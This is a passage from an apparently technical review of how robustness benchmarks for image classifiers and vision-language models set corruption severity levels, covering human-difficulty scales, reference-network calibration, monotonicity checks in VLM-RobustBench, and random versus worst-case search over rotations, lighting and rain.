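VIF only suits corruptions that can be described, patch by patch, as weakened detail plus noise. Rotating a photograph by 10 degrees moves every detail, so VIF would drop sharply even though a person could still see almost everything. VCR therefore leaves out geometric perturbations.

The human curves come from crowd workers using their own screens, at unknown viewing distances and in unknown light. Qualification tests and sanity checks removed careless participants, but even a careful participant can miss a faint object on a dim laptop. A laboratory study avoids this problem, but with 19 participants instead of thousands.

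Uniform weighting is also a choice, and it gives a tenth of the score to images with a visual change between 0.9 and 1, which a camera may never produce. Shen and colleagues say testers can use other weights, for example to favour heavy snow for a network that will work in the Arctic. In the invented example, giving the milder half of the range 80% of the weight widens network A's lead from 1.8 points to 5.5.

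Equal visual change doesn't mean equal difficulty for people. In their 2022 study, which introduced an earlier version of the measure, Hu and colleagues asked about 2,000 crowd workers whether images showed a car, and looked for the visual change at which accuracy fell significantly below accuracy on the originals. The limit was 0.98 for defocus blur, 0.91 for Gaussian noise, 0.84 for frost and 0.48 for colour jitter, which shifts the colours at random. At a visual change of 0.6, people still recognise a blurred car as well as a sharp one, but not a recoloured one. The limits also depend on the images. For JPEG compression, the limit fell from 0.94 to 0.60 on the tiny images of CIFAR-10.

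Image-quality scores predict network behaviour even less well. *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network Robustness* (Drenkow and Unberath, 2025) compares four such scores with the accuracy of three networks on all 75 corrupted versions in ImageNet-C and reports rank correlations between 0.01 and 0.43. Unlike VIF, all four scores work without the original image, so the result casts doubt on the general approach but does not test VIF itself.

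Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2025) built *RobustSpring*, a benchmark for networks that estimate motion and depth from video. Their dataset was so large that they used only one severity per corruption, so they tuned all 20 corruptions to degrade the images equally. Their target was 0.7 on SSIM, a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. But SSIM is much more sensitive to noise than to blur, and noise that looked about as bad as the other corruptions scored 0.2. They gave noise its own target and checked the strengths in a small study with viewers.

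### Levels set by human performance

The direct remedy is to define severity by how well people perform on the perturbed images. Hu and colleagues require a network to be at least as accurate on perturbed images as on the originals, as long as the visual change stays within the range that people tolerate. A second version applies the same rule to the consistency of the network's predictions. ImageNet-C's brightness levels go beyond the tolerated range, while its frost, defocus blur and Gaussian noise levels do not cover all of it.

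None of the 13 networks met either requirement with 95% confidence. The failures were often small. On Gaussian noise, for example, ResNet-50's accuracy at telling cars from other things fell from 99.5% to 99.1%. The rule is also strict by design. A network with exactly equal accuracy would still fail, because the estimate has to show a gain larger than the sampling error. The rankings are more informative. RLAT ranked first of seven networks on CIFAR-10-C's JPEG images but fifth within the human range.

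Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, put every corruption on one scale of human difficulty. They took existing human answers for 65 conditions, each a single corruption at one strength, and computed

$$\text{score}=\frac{\bar l_{d}-\bar l_{ud}}{s_{ud}}$$

Here $\bar l_d$ is the average of people's accuracy on the distorted images, after converting each accuracy *p* to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). $\bar l_{ud}$ is the same average for undistorted images, and $s_{ud}$ is the standard deviation of those values across participants. If people are right 95% of the time on undistorted images and 80% on distorted ones, and the standard deviation is 0.5, the score is (1.39 − 2.94)/0.5, or −3.1. Any other corruption that scores −3.1 is equally hard for people, whatever its parameter value.

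The scores fell into four groups, from nearly undistorted to unrecognisable. In 11 of the 65 conditions, people did not do significantly better than guessing. Such conditions are not valid tests, and a fixed grid does not identify them. People's mistakes were also more similar across corruptions of equal difficulty than across weak and strong versions of one corruption, which is a good reason to compare networks at equal difficulty. However, the scale is based on only four participants per condition, so each condition's position is approximate.

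Li and colleagues set the strongest level of each distortion in LAION-C so that either people or a mid-sized network would do no better than chance, and chose the milder levels so that accuracy would decline gradually. The levels therefore span the range in which scores can differ, but the strongest level marks the limit of human performance for some distortions and the limit of one network's performance for others.

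Quality ratings cost less to collect than recognition tests. *DistortBench* (2026), which tests whether models can identify the type and strength of a distortion, takes most of its images from a collection that crowd workers had rated for quality. The average rating falls from 4.08 at level 1 to 2.01 at level 5, in steps of about half a point, and for 22 of the 25 distortions taken from that collection, rated quality never rises with the level. Such ratings confirm the order of the levels but don't measure whether people can still recognise the object.

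### Levels set by a reference network

A tester can also make levels equally hard for a chosen network, which requires no human participants. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider et al., 2023) does this for Continuously Changing Corruptions, a benchmark for test-time adaptation on a long stream of images in which one ImageNet-C corruption blends into the next. If difficulty jumped whenever the corruption changed, it would be unclear whether a fall in accuracy came from harder images or from failing adaptation.

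Press and colleagues divided the five severity levels into steps of 0.25 and applied corruptions in pairs. They ran an ordinary ResNet-50 on 5,000 photographs for every combination, more than 463 million images. The resulting image stream moves from one corruption to the next by raising one severity or lowering the other. Each step is the one that keeps ResNet-50 closest to a target accuracy, which is 34% for the easy version, 17% for the medium and 2% for the hard.

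This exposed failures that an older test had missed. The adaptation method ETA reached 43.8% accuracy on a plain sequence of ImageNet-C corruptions, where the unadapted network got 18.0%. On the medium version of the new benchmark, ETA fell to 1.1%, against 17.3% without adaptation. The new stream is also ten times as long, so its steady difficulty explains only part of the drop. Researchers still use the benchmark, including in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026).

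Xu and colleagues object that using a reference network, such as AlexNet in mCE, replaces one arbitrary scale with another. A level that is "equally hard" for ResNet-50 may be easy for a network that handles noise well. Press and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing that the accuracy of unadapted vision transformers, a different kind of network, also stayed steady along the stream. The method still can't detect an invalid image, because a network's accuracy can be 2% whether the object is hard to see or gone.

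### Levels in physical units

When a camera has a known job, severity can be a quantity that someone could measure on site. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tests detectors that look for missing people in drone images. Its low-light levels are exposure losses of 1.6, 2.9 and 4.5 stops, where each stop halves the light. Its haze levels are optical depths, a measure of how much light the air blocks. At the strongest level of smoke, an optical depth of 1.39, about a quarter of the light from the ground gets through.

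An agency can compare these numbers with its own camera and weather. At 4.5 stops, a dim dusk, all three detectors found nobody. On 300 real night photographs, they found 2 of 759 people. Vinaykumar and Kamasani chose the levels to run from mild to severe without fitting them to real incidents, so the levels do not correspond to particular fires or storms.

They also required a measured property of the images, such as average contrast, to move in one direction from level to level, and checked this on 20 photographs. Eight of the nine corruptions passed. They found no usable measure for rain, because streaks add sharp edges while the veil of rain blurs edges.

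Physical units do not make corruptions equally hard either. At their strongest level, smoke and dust leave nearly the same contrast and have similar optical depths, but the detector YOLOv11 found 39% of the people in smoke and 6% in dust. Object size also matters. Vinaykumar and Kamasani scale motion blur to image width, so the strongest level smears 100 pixels in one dataset and 16 in the other, although most people in both are a similar size in pixels. The same level can therefore smear a person across more than their own width in one dataset and barely soften their outline in the other.

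## Severity levels tested on vision-language models

Numbered severity levels imply that a higher number means a harder image. If so, a tester who sees a model cope with level 3 can skip levels 1 and 2. *VLM-RobustBench* tests whether this holds for vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and reply in text.

The benchmark has 49 perturbations. Seven are either on or off, such as flipping the picture or inverting its colours. The other 42 each have a low, a mid and a high level, which makes 133 settings in all. For example, the three levels are 5, 15 and 30 degrees for rotation, and 80, 50 and 20 for JPEG quality. The researchers ordered the levels so that the picture looks steadily worse, but they report no trial with human viewers.

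The main results in *VLM-RobustBench* cover nine models with downloadable weights, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. Each model answered 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, which mostly tests what a model can see in a picture, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which tests expert reasoning in subjects from science to the humanities. On unaltered pictures, the models averaged 88% on MMBench and 36% on MMMU-Pro. A later version of the paper tests 15 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and reaches the same main conclusions.

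### Two checks on the order of the levels

Both checks start from the accuracy drop, which is clean accuracy minus accuracy under the perturbation. The monotonicity violation indicator is 1 if the drop is larger at the low level than at the mid level, or larger at mid than at high, and 0 otherwise. The violation rate is the share of cases with a 1, where a case is one model under one graded perturbation.

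The other check is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, between the level and the drop. The levels have ranks 1, 2 and 3, and the drops get ranks from smallest to largest. If *d* is the difference between the two ranks at a level, then for three levels without ties

$$\rho = 1-\frac{\sum d^2}{4}$$

A value of 1 means the drop grows with every level, and −1 means it shrinks with every level. The table shows both checks for the average drops, in percentage points, of the three Qwen3-VL models on MMBench.

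| Perturbation | Low | Mid | High | Violation | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 2.31 | 13.05 | 28.65 | 0 | 1 |
| Elastic transform | 0.78 | 6.02 | 25.32 | 0 | 1 |
| Solarising | 5.47 | 5.00 | 9.03 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Glass blur | 6.96 | 5.59 | 4.10 | 1 | −1 |

For solarising, the drops have ranks 2, 1 and 3, which differ from the level ranks by 1, 1 and 0, so ρ is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Over the four rows, the violation rate is 50% and the average ρ is 0.38.

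Over all nine models and 42 graded perturbations, the violation rate was 30.2% on MMBench, with an average ρ of 0.71, and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro, with an average ρ of 0.34. It is unclear whether these rates count ties as violations. The paper's main text excludes ties, but the caption above these figures describes cases where the drop "does not strictly increase", which would include them.

Neither check accounts for the size of a reversal, so a reversal of one question out of 869 raises the violation rate as much as a reversal of 80. Perturbations with no effect would produce a violation rate of about 83%, or somewhat less with ties, because the three drops would fall in random order and five of the six possible orders contain a violation. The rates are therefore better read against that baseline than on a scale from 0% to 100%.

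### What did the damage

Upsampling, which enlarges the picture, lowered MMBench scores the most. At the high severity level, the nine models lost an average of 31 points under upsampling and 25 under elastic transform. These two perturbations and zoom blur also caused most of the losses on MMMU-Pro, although no drop there exceeded 15 points. Strong JPEG compression lowered the Qwen3-VL and InternVL models' MMBench scores by less than one point.

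The researchers think that interpolation artefacts, the small errors from computing new pixels, cause most of the large failures. The upsampling result is puzzling, though, because enlarging a picture sixfold discards nothing, while shrinking it to 15% of its size discards information and yet lowered each family's score by only 5 to 10 points. The published parameters for upsampling give only the scale. If the program crops the enlarged picture back to its original size, the model receives only one thirty-sixth of the scene, and the high severity level tests the effect of missing content.

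Some perturbations can also change the right answer. The benchmark keeps the questions and expected answers fixed, but a horizontal flip swaps left and right, and a colour inversion makes a white van black. The flip lowered the MMBench score by 6.9 points and the inversion by 10.1. Among MMBench categories, scores fell most on questions about image style, as one would expect if inverting, solarising or greying a picture changes its style.

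Solarising inverts every pixel brighter than a threshold set by the severity level. On a diagram with black lettering on white paper, even the low level turns the paper black, leaving little visible except the grey edges of the letters. That may be why the low and mid levels did about equal damage.

### The inverted pattern for glass blur

Glass blur was the most harmful perturbation at the low level, with drops of 8.1 points on MMBench and 5.5 on MMMU-Pro, and it did less harm as the level rose. Gemma-3-12B lost 10.7 points on MMBench at the low level, 8.2 at mid and 5.5 at high. The drop was smaller at mid than at low for eight of the nine models on MMBench and for all nine on MMMU-Pro.

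*VLM-RobustBench* also contrasts glass blur with darkening, which lowered MMBench scores by only 1.6 points at the high level, and calls the contrast a severity paradox. This finding is much weaker than the inversion because the levels of the two perturbations were not on a common scale.

The design of the grid may explain the inversion. Glass blur, as ImageNet-C defines it, smooths the picture, swaps neighbouring pixels and smooths it again. For glass blur, *VLM-RobustBench* lists only the width of the smoothing, at 0.5, 0.9 and 1.3. If the swapping is the same at every level, stronger smoothing partly hides the scrambled pixels, so the scrambling is most visible at the low level. The researchers suspect that vision-language models are sensitive to scrambling because most of them cut a picture into small patches and rely on the arrangement of pixels within each one. Neither explanation has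 been tested. A tester could check the first by holding the smoothing fixed and varying only the swapping.

### Chance, guessing from the text, and resizing

Removing the image from every model's input lowered accuracy by 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. Models can evidently work out or guess many MMMU-Pro answers from the question and its options. Perturbing the image can then lower accuracy only slightly at any severity level, so how the levels rank by accuracy is left to chance.

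In samples this small, chance can noticeably change the measured drop in accuracy. At the low level on MMMU-Pro, a typical perturbation turned 2.16% of the 532 answers from right to wrong and 1.74% from wrong to right. That is about 11 answers lost and 9 gained, a net drop of 0.4 points. A different sample of questions would typically shift that difference by about the square root of 20, or 4.5 answers, which is 0.9 points. The average drop is 0.4 points at the low level, 0.9 at mid and 1.7 at high, so the steps between levels are smaller than the chance variation. On MMBench the average drops are 0.7, 1.9 and 4.6 points, and the steps are larger than the chance variation of 0.6 to 1.0 points.

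The researchers reject chance as an explanation for the small reversals because they fixed the random seeds, so every run gives the same images. But a fixed seed only makes the result repeatable, and other questions or another seed would produce other small reversals. Elsewhere they concede that gains of less than half a point may be noise. They also call two settings "truly adversarial" because Qwen3-VL-4B did worse with the altered picture than with none. For one of them, elastic transform at the high level, the drop was 7.4 points, compared with 7.1 for removing the image, a difference of one or two questions.

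The same model scored above its clean accuracy in 74% of the 133 settings on MMMU-Pro. The researchers take this as a sign that the model hardly uses the image. Its single clean run may instead have scored a little low, since the same clean score is used in all 133 comparisons.

Guessing and chance together explain the higher violation rate on MMMU-Pro well, but they do not explain the glass blur results. The models all saw the same altered pictures, so their results are not independent. However, Gemma's drop on MMBench under glass blur was about 45 questions smaller at high severity than at low, a difference far larger than chance would produce.

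Another possible cause is the model's own image processing, which may shrink a picture or cut it into tiles before it reaches the network. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) hypothesizes that processing a picture at several scales may partly make up for blur, while a network with a fixed input size may lose fine detail more readily. It notes that the models it compares also differ in size and numerical precision. *VLM-RobustBench* provides only thin evidence. Strong pixelation lowered InternVL models' scores by 13 points and Qwen models' by 6, which would fit a difference in resizing, but the families differ in many other ways. Low-level glass blur did more harm than high-level glass blur in all four families, so one model's resizing cannot be the whole cause. To check whether resizing is responsible, a tester would have to save the picture as each model receives it after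 resizing and compare the severity levels there.

Mild corruption can also raise accuracy for reasons other than better vision. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 models under 19 corruptions at five levels. Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy, partly through unstable switches from a wrong option to the right one, while the probabilities the model gave to the answer options got worse. The study used only questions whose answers respond to corruption. This excludes many questions that a model could answer from the text, but it also means the reported drops are not comparable with drops on a full question set.

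### Folding several signals into one index

If accuracy is an unreliable guide, a tester might add other signals to it. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *BRUCE*, do this for seven vision-language models on chemistry and mathematics questions. They apply blur, low contrast, rotation and centre cropping at four levels each, and compute a Robustness Corruption Index, where lower is better:

$$\text{RCI}=\frac{D_{acc}+D_{cal}+D_{ent}+D_{fail}}{4}$$

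*D*<sub>acc</sub> is the share of clean accuracy lost. *D*<sub>cal</sub> is the change in calibration error, the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. *D*<sub>ent</sub> is the loss of variety in the model's answers, and it is high if the model starts to pick the same letter every time. *D*<sub>fail</sub> weights the answers that went from right to wrong by type of failure, such as misread text or faulty spatial reasoning.

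Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, so that *D*<sub>acc</sub> is 0.25, and the other three parts are 0.10 (for confidence), 0.20 and 0.25. The index is the average of the four, 0.20. When a model gives no confidence values, Rehman and Shafique average the remaining three parts, so the same model would score 0.23. Leaving out a part keeps the score the same only if that part would have equalled the average of the other three, so their claim that a missing part neither helps nor harms a model is not true in general.

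The published results show that the index is hard to interpret. On one set of chemistry exam questions, Claude Opus 4.7 got no clean question right, so computing its *D*<sub>acc</sub> requires dividing by zero. Its average index is still 0.298, better than the 0.312 of GPT-4.1, which shared the highest clean accuracy at 21.7%. On another set, LLaVA-NeXT's average accuracy was 39.36% both before and after perturbation, yet its average and maximum index are both 0.182, so its index was 0.182 in every condition.

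A companion index for pictures cropped from one side includes crop size as one of its five equally weighted parts. At a 60% crop, that part adds 0.12 even if the model answers every question as before. Rehman and Shafique show a case where the index rose to 0.15 while the answer stayed correct, and they read the rise as an early warning, but most of it may come from the crop-size part. Scores without this part correlated at about 0.95 with the full version, so including it matters little for comparing models, but it is a problem when testing whether severity predicts harm, because the index already includes severity.

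The accuracy curves for cropping were not monotonic either. Several models improved at intermediate crops, and Rehman and Shafique suggest that cropping can remove distracting content. On the exam questions, five of the seven models did better on the perturbed pictures than on the clean ones, but chance is at least as likely an explanation. Every clean accuracy is a multiple of 1/46, which implies a set of 46 questions, so one answer changes accuracy by 2.2 points.

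### Leaving out or merging levels

*SwordBench* drops ImageNet-C's level 5 after a visual check of the images, because the object is often hidden, and uses level 4 for its noise tests instead. For CLIP, one of its three image models, accuracy fell most at level 5. Removing invalid images is right, but dropping the whole level also removes images that people can still recognise. With human data like that of Xu and colleagues, a tester could drop only the conditions in which people can only guess.

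Dropping the strongest level can also change which network scores higher overall. In the invented figures below, network B does worse than A on mild damage but better on heavy damage.

| Network | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | All five | Without level 5 | Merged into three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81% | 79% | 74% | 66% | 55% | 71.0% | 75.0% | 68.3% |
| B | 78% | 76% | 73% | 69% | 64% | 72.0% | 74.0% | 70.7% |

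Averaged over five levels, B leads by one point, but over four it trails by one. The last column merges levels 1 and 2 into "low" and levels 3 and 4 into "mid", with level 5 as "high". It includes all the same results, but level 5 now makes up a third of the average instead of a fifth, and B's lead grows to 2.4 points.

Merging severity levels also affects scores in *VLM-RobustBench*, which uses two averages. Its mean Corruption Error combines the three levels of each graded perturbation before averaging, so the seven on-or-off perturbations make up 7 of 49 entries, or 14% of the score. Its mean over all settings counts every level separately, so the same seven make up 7 of 133, or 5%. Flips and colour inversion, which are on-or-off, were among the most harmful changes on MMBench, so a model that handles them badly looks worse by mean Corruption Error.

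Testing only the strongest level saves the most computing time, but it reliably finds the largest drop only if harm rises with the level. For the Qwen3-VL models on MMBench, testing glass blur only at the high level would show a drop of 4.1 points and miss the 7.0-point drop at the low level.

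## Rotations and shifts: random samples against the worst case

A fixed severity grid tests only the settings the tester chose. *VLM-RobustBench* rotates pictures by 5, 15 and 30 degrees, so a failure that occurs only between 9 and 12 degrees doesn't lower a model's score. To test the angles in between, a tester can sample them at random or search for the harmful ones, and the two methods can give very different scores for the same network.

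Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, measured that difference for geometric perturbations, which move the content of an image around. They rotated each picture by up to 30 degrees either way and shifted it by up to about 10% of its size in each direction, which is 3 pixels for CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels for their 299-pixel ImageNet images. They kept the limits small so that the altered picture would still look like the original. Three numbers describe each alteration: an angle θ, a horizontal shift δu and a vertical shift δv. A pixel at position (*u*, *v*), counted from the centre, moves to

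$$u'=u\cos\theta-v\sin\theta+\delta u,\qquad v'=u\sin\theta+v\cos\theta+\delta v$$

With a 30-degree rotation and no shift, a detail 100 pixels to the right of the centre moves to a point 87 pixels to the right of the centre and 50 pixels above it. Most new positions fall between pixels, so the program fills the new picture by bilinear interpolation.

### Four ways to pick an angle and a shift

The simplest method draws one random setting per picture. Worst-of-*k* sampling draws *k* random settings and keeps the one on which the network does worst. Engstrom and colleagues used *k* = 10. Their grid search tried every combination of 31 equally spaced angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, 775 settings in total, and counted a picture as correct only if the network got all of them right. Their gradient search started from a random setting and took 200 steps, each changing the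 angle and the two shifts in the direction that would raise the network's loss fastest.

The table gives the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks.

| Method | Effort per picture | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alteration | | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random draw | 1 setting | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search | 200 steps | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 | 10 settings | 20.1% | 47.8% |
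| Grid search | 775 settings | 2.8% | 31.4% |

A tester could truthfully report that the CIFAR-10 network is 61% accurate or 3% accurate under the same small rotations and shifts. The gradient search needed 200 steps and full access to the network's internals, but it lowered accuracy no more than a single random draw did, and far less than ten random draws.

### Why gradient search fails with three parameters

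Gradient search works well when it can change every pixel separately. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and with that many to adjust, searches from different starting points tend to reach similarly high losses. A rotation and shift together have only three numbers to adjust, the angle and the horizontal and vertical distances, and the search gets stuck. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift and found a rugged surface with many low peaks. If a network fails on a picture only between −17 and −14 degrees, and the loss has a small, harmless peak at 4 degrees, a search that starts at 2 degrees climbs to 4 and stays there. For handwritten digits, the surface had fewer peaks but large flat areas, where there is almost no slope for the search to follow.

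Gradient search can therefore make a fragile network look robust. Engstrom and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on randomly rotated and shifted pictures. Its accuracy was 65.96% on unaltered pictures and 66.05% under gradient search, but grid search cut it to 32.9%.

Gradient search seems to work better on colour parameters than on rotation. *Investigating the Semantic Robustness of CLIP-based Zero-Shot Anomaly Segmentation* (2024) tests a model that marks defects in product photographs. Searches over hue and saturation alone lowered the model's performance more than searches that also included rotation, which the paper attributes to the uneven loss surface for the rotation angle. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022) applies gradient search to hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation, so its rotation results deserve the most suspicion.

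### The arithmetic of ten draws

If each random draw fails 10% of the time and the draws are independent, the chance that at least one of ten fails is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The calculation assumes that every picture is equally fragile. In practice some pictures survive any small rotation and others fail at most of them, so a failure on one draw makes a failure on the next draw of the same picture more likely. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of allowed settings that fool the network on picture *i*, then for *n* pictures

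$$\text{accuracy under worst-of-}k=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)^k$$

In each of these three invented test sets, one random draw fails 10% of the time.

| How the failures are spread | Worst of ten fails |
|---|---|
| Every picture fails at 10% of settings | 65% |
| Half the pictures fail at 20% of settings, the rest never | 45% |
| One picture in ten fails at every setting, the rest never | 10% |

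The worst-of-ten failure rate is highest when failures are independent across draws, and it moves closer to the single-draw rate as failures concentrate in a few pictures.

Engstrom's results lie between the two extremes. If the ten trials were independent, worst-of-ten accuracy on CIFAR-10 would be 0.609¹⁰, or 0.7%, but the measured accuracy was 20.1%. On ImageNet the figures were 1.0% predicted and 47.8% measured. Part of the ImageNet gap comes from the 24% of pictures that the network got wrong even before rotation. Leaving those out raises the predicted accuracy only to about 12%, so the other pictures must also differ greatly in fragility.

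On most pictures only a few of the grid settings fooled the network, but on a significant minority 20% or more did. Ten random draws have an 89% chance of catching a picture that fails at 20% of settings, but only a 10% chance of catching one that fails at 1%. This is why grid search found so many failures that worst-of-ten missed. A tester needs about 300 random draws for a 95% chance of catching a picture that fails at 1% of settings.

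### Empty corners

Rotating a square picture by 30 degrees pushes about 15% of it out of the frame and leaves the same area empty in the corners. Engstrom and colleagues filled the gaps with black. A network might then fail because content is missing or because its training images had no black triangles, rather than because of the rotation itself.

To test whether lost content caused the failures, they put each picture on a larger black canvas, so that nothing left the frame, and trained new networks on these pictures. Under grid search, the ordinary ImageNet network scored 15.4% with the canvas and 31.4% without it, so lost content does not explain the failures.

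The fill matters a good deal. Engstrom and colleagues trained three CIFAR-10 networks on randomly rotated and shifted pictures, one with black fill, one with mirror fill (which continues the picture as a reflection), and one with a random choice between the two for each picture.

| Fill in training | Grid search, black fill | Grid search, mirror fill |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 59.9% | 40.6% |
| Mirror | 41.5% | 54.0% |
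| Both, chosen at random | 57.0% | 52.6% |

Each network trained on a single fill learned to handle both rotation and that kind of border, so the tester's choice of fill determines which network scores best. For the ordinary network, mirror fill was easier than black under random draws (66.4% accuracy against 60.8%) and harder under grid search (5.4% against 8.1%). The 8.1% is puzzling because the main experiment gives 2.8% for an ordinary network with black fill. A coarser grid in the second experiment would raise the figure in this way, but Engstrom and colleagues do not explain the difference.

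Testers still make this choice. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026), which tests vision-language models on 250 scientific figures, rotates each figure by 15 degrees and fills the corners with white. The fill is nearly invisible on a chart with a white background but would stand out in a night photograph.

When the network's output is also an image, the corners cause problems in both the input and the output. In the defect-marking study, the output was rotated upright again before scoring and its corners were filled with zeros. As a result, the search settled near 0 degrees slightly too often.

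Some geometric perturbations leave no gaps in the image. A circular shift moves pixels that leave one side to the opposite side, and a flip or a quarter turn keeps every pixel. *What DINO saw* (2026) applies all three to DINOv2, an image model from Meta, and scores how well it labels the regions of a photograph on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.762 on unaltered pictures, 0.760 after a circular shift, 0.476 after a vertical flip and 0.456 after a quarter turn. Border gaps cannot have caused the last two drops. But a quarter turn is far outside Engstrom's 30 degrees, so the result is weak evidence about a slightly tilted camera.

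### Range, grid step and number of queries

Grid search over shifts alone cut the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 66.2%. Rotations alone cut it to 24.7%, and both together cut it to 2.8%. Adding settings to a worst-case test can never raise the score, because any picture that failed before still counts as a failure. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists this as one of five properties that any robustness measure should have. An average over settings lacks this property, since adding mild settings raises the average.

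A coarse grid can miss failures between its points. Engstrom's ImageNet grid had steps of 2 degrees and 12 pixels, which skips eleven whole-pixel shifts between neighbouring points. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) compares the same kind of 775-point grid with a 7,500-point grid in some of its experiments. The finer grid lowered accuracy only slightly, so 775 points are probably enough for small rotations and shifts.

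A handful of values may be enough to test a perturbation with a single parameter. Liu, Jiang and colleagues measured how far a model's internal representation of an image moves under perturbation, using the radius of the smallest ball that encloses the representations of all the altered versions. For JPEG compression on a CLIP model, the measured radius grew with the number of quality settings they tried, then levelled off at about five equally spaced settings or about 20 random ones. Equal spacing always includes the strongest setting, while the strongest of five random draws lies on average only five sixths of the way there. A few equally spaced values probably work less well for rotation, where the harmful angles are scattered.

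The gap between a worst-case score and the true worst-case accuracy therefore depends on how thoroughly the rotations and shifts were searched. To interpret the score, a reader needs at least the following details.

| What to report | Engstrom's ImageNet grid search |
|---|---|
| Parameters and their ranges | Rotation ±30 degrees, shift ±24 pixels each way |
| Step, or number and distribution of random draws | 31 angles and 5 shifts each way, equally spaced |
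| Fill and interpolation | Black, bilinear |
| Queries per picture | Up to 775 |
| Pictures counted | All, including those misclassified before alteration |

For a search that adapts as it goes, the tester should add the algorithm, its starting points and its stopping rule.

### Searching over light, rain and fog

Brightness, contrast, blur and fog also have parameters that a tester can search. A grid soon becomes too large to test, since five values for each of 12 parameters make 244 million combinations. Testers then use black-box search, which uses only the network's outputs and concentrates its queries near settings that have already worsened the network's results.

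Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far, which predicts the loss at untried settings and the uncertainty of each prediction. It then picks the next setting by balancing high predicted loss against high uncertainty. *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2022) uses it to choose starting rotations for a gradient search, to keep the search from getting stuck on the nearest low peak in the loss. Evolutionary search keeps a population of settings, discards the harmless ones and varies the rest. CMA-ES, a common version, draws a batch of settings from a bell-shaped distribution, moves and reshapes the distribution towards the most harmful ones, and repeats. Any such method ought to beat plain random search, which *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets* (2019) describes as often a very strong baseline.

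*When Lighting Deceives* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) relit 300 photographs with three artificial light sources, using CMA-ES to search over the position, intensity and radius of each. *A Semantic Decoupling-Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed the same protocol with simulated rain, searching over the lighting and the density, length, width, direction, brightness and blur of the streaks. The table gives the accuracy of four CLIP models.

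| Model | Unaltered | Random lighting | Searched lighting | Searched rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 71% | 46% | 35% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 81% | 64% | 42% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 93% | 84% | 58% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 67% | 51% | 54% |

Random lighting accounts for about half of OpenCLIP's drop. It is unclear how much of the other half is due to clever searching, because the search could try up to 4,000 settings per photograph (20 in each of 200 rounds), while the random figure appears to come from a single draw. Engstrom's CIFAR-10 network lost 41 points when the number of random draws rose from one to ten. A fair comparison would give random sampling the same 4,000 tries. The rain study has no random rain, so its results don't separate the effect of searching from the effect of rain.

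Searches also push images towards the edge of what is realistic. GPT-4o rated the naturalness of the lighting images on a 4-point scale, and its average for OpenCLIP's images fell from 3.65 for the originals to 2.56 for random lighting and 2.11 for searched lighting. In the rain study, the program could blend in a fixed rain layer with a weight of up to 0.7, leaving the original photograph as little as 30% of the mix. Penalties for unnatural images kept the search from such extremes, but the score still depends on the strength of those penalties.

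In both studies, success depended on the query budget. The lighting search's success kept rising until about 200 rounds, while the rain search's rose as the batch grew from 5 to 15 settings and then levelled off.

### Current vision-language models

Weissl, Breitembach and Stocco (2026), in *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models*, searched over combinations of twelve image perturbations, including blur, noise, contrast, fog and snow, each with a continuous severity from 0 to 1. The severities together could not exceed 1, so the search could not set them all high. The models had to draw boxes around named objects. Each run could test up to 5,050 candidates, and it stopped early once the overlap between the model's boxes and the correct ones fell to 0.25 or less while the changes stayed small.

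On pictures with a single object, altering only the image made Qwen3-VL-4B's boxes fail on 4% of the pictures, after an average of about 4,500 candidates. InternVL3.5-8B failed on 78%, after about 260. These rates are not perfectly comparable, because Weissl and colleagues tested each model only on pictures it handled correctly when unaltered. There were 95 such pictures for Qwen and 32 for InternVL, so InternVL's 78% amounts to 25 pictures.

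They also asked online workers to do the same task on a sample of the altered inputs, some of which also had altered prompts. The workers judged 60 to 76% of the inputs clear enough to attempt and rejected 11 to 16% because the image was unclear. Agreement between workers was low, at 0.2 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On the inputs they accepted, the workers' boxes overlapped the correct ones by about 0.5 on average, compared with 0.01 to 0.24 for the models. Most of the failures are probably real, but a failure rate from a search needs a validity check far more than one from random draws, because a search selects for any setting that makes the model fail, including settings that make the image unreadable.

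*Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) compares search with random testing on GPT-5-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and other models that interpret scenes inside a car. Weissl and colleagues did not make this comparison for their own search. The search in the 2026 paper found substantially more failures than random testing in most configurations. The number of failures depended on the cutoff for calling an answer a failure, and below a cutoff of 0.7 the search found failures only in the smaller models.

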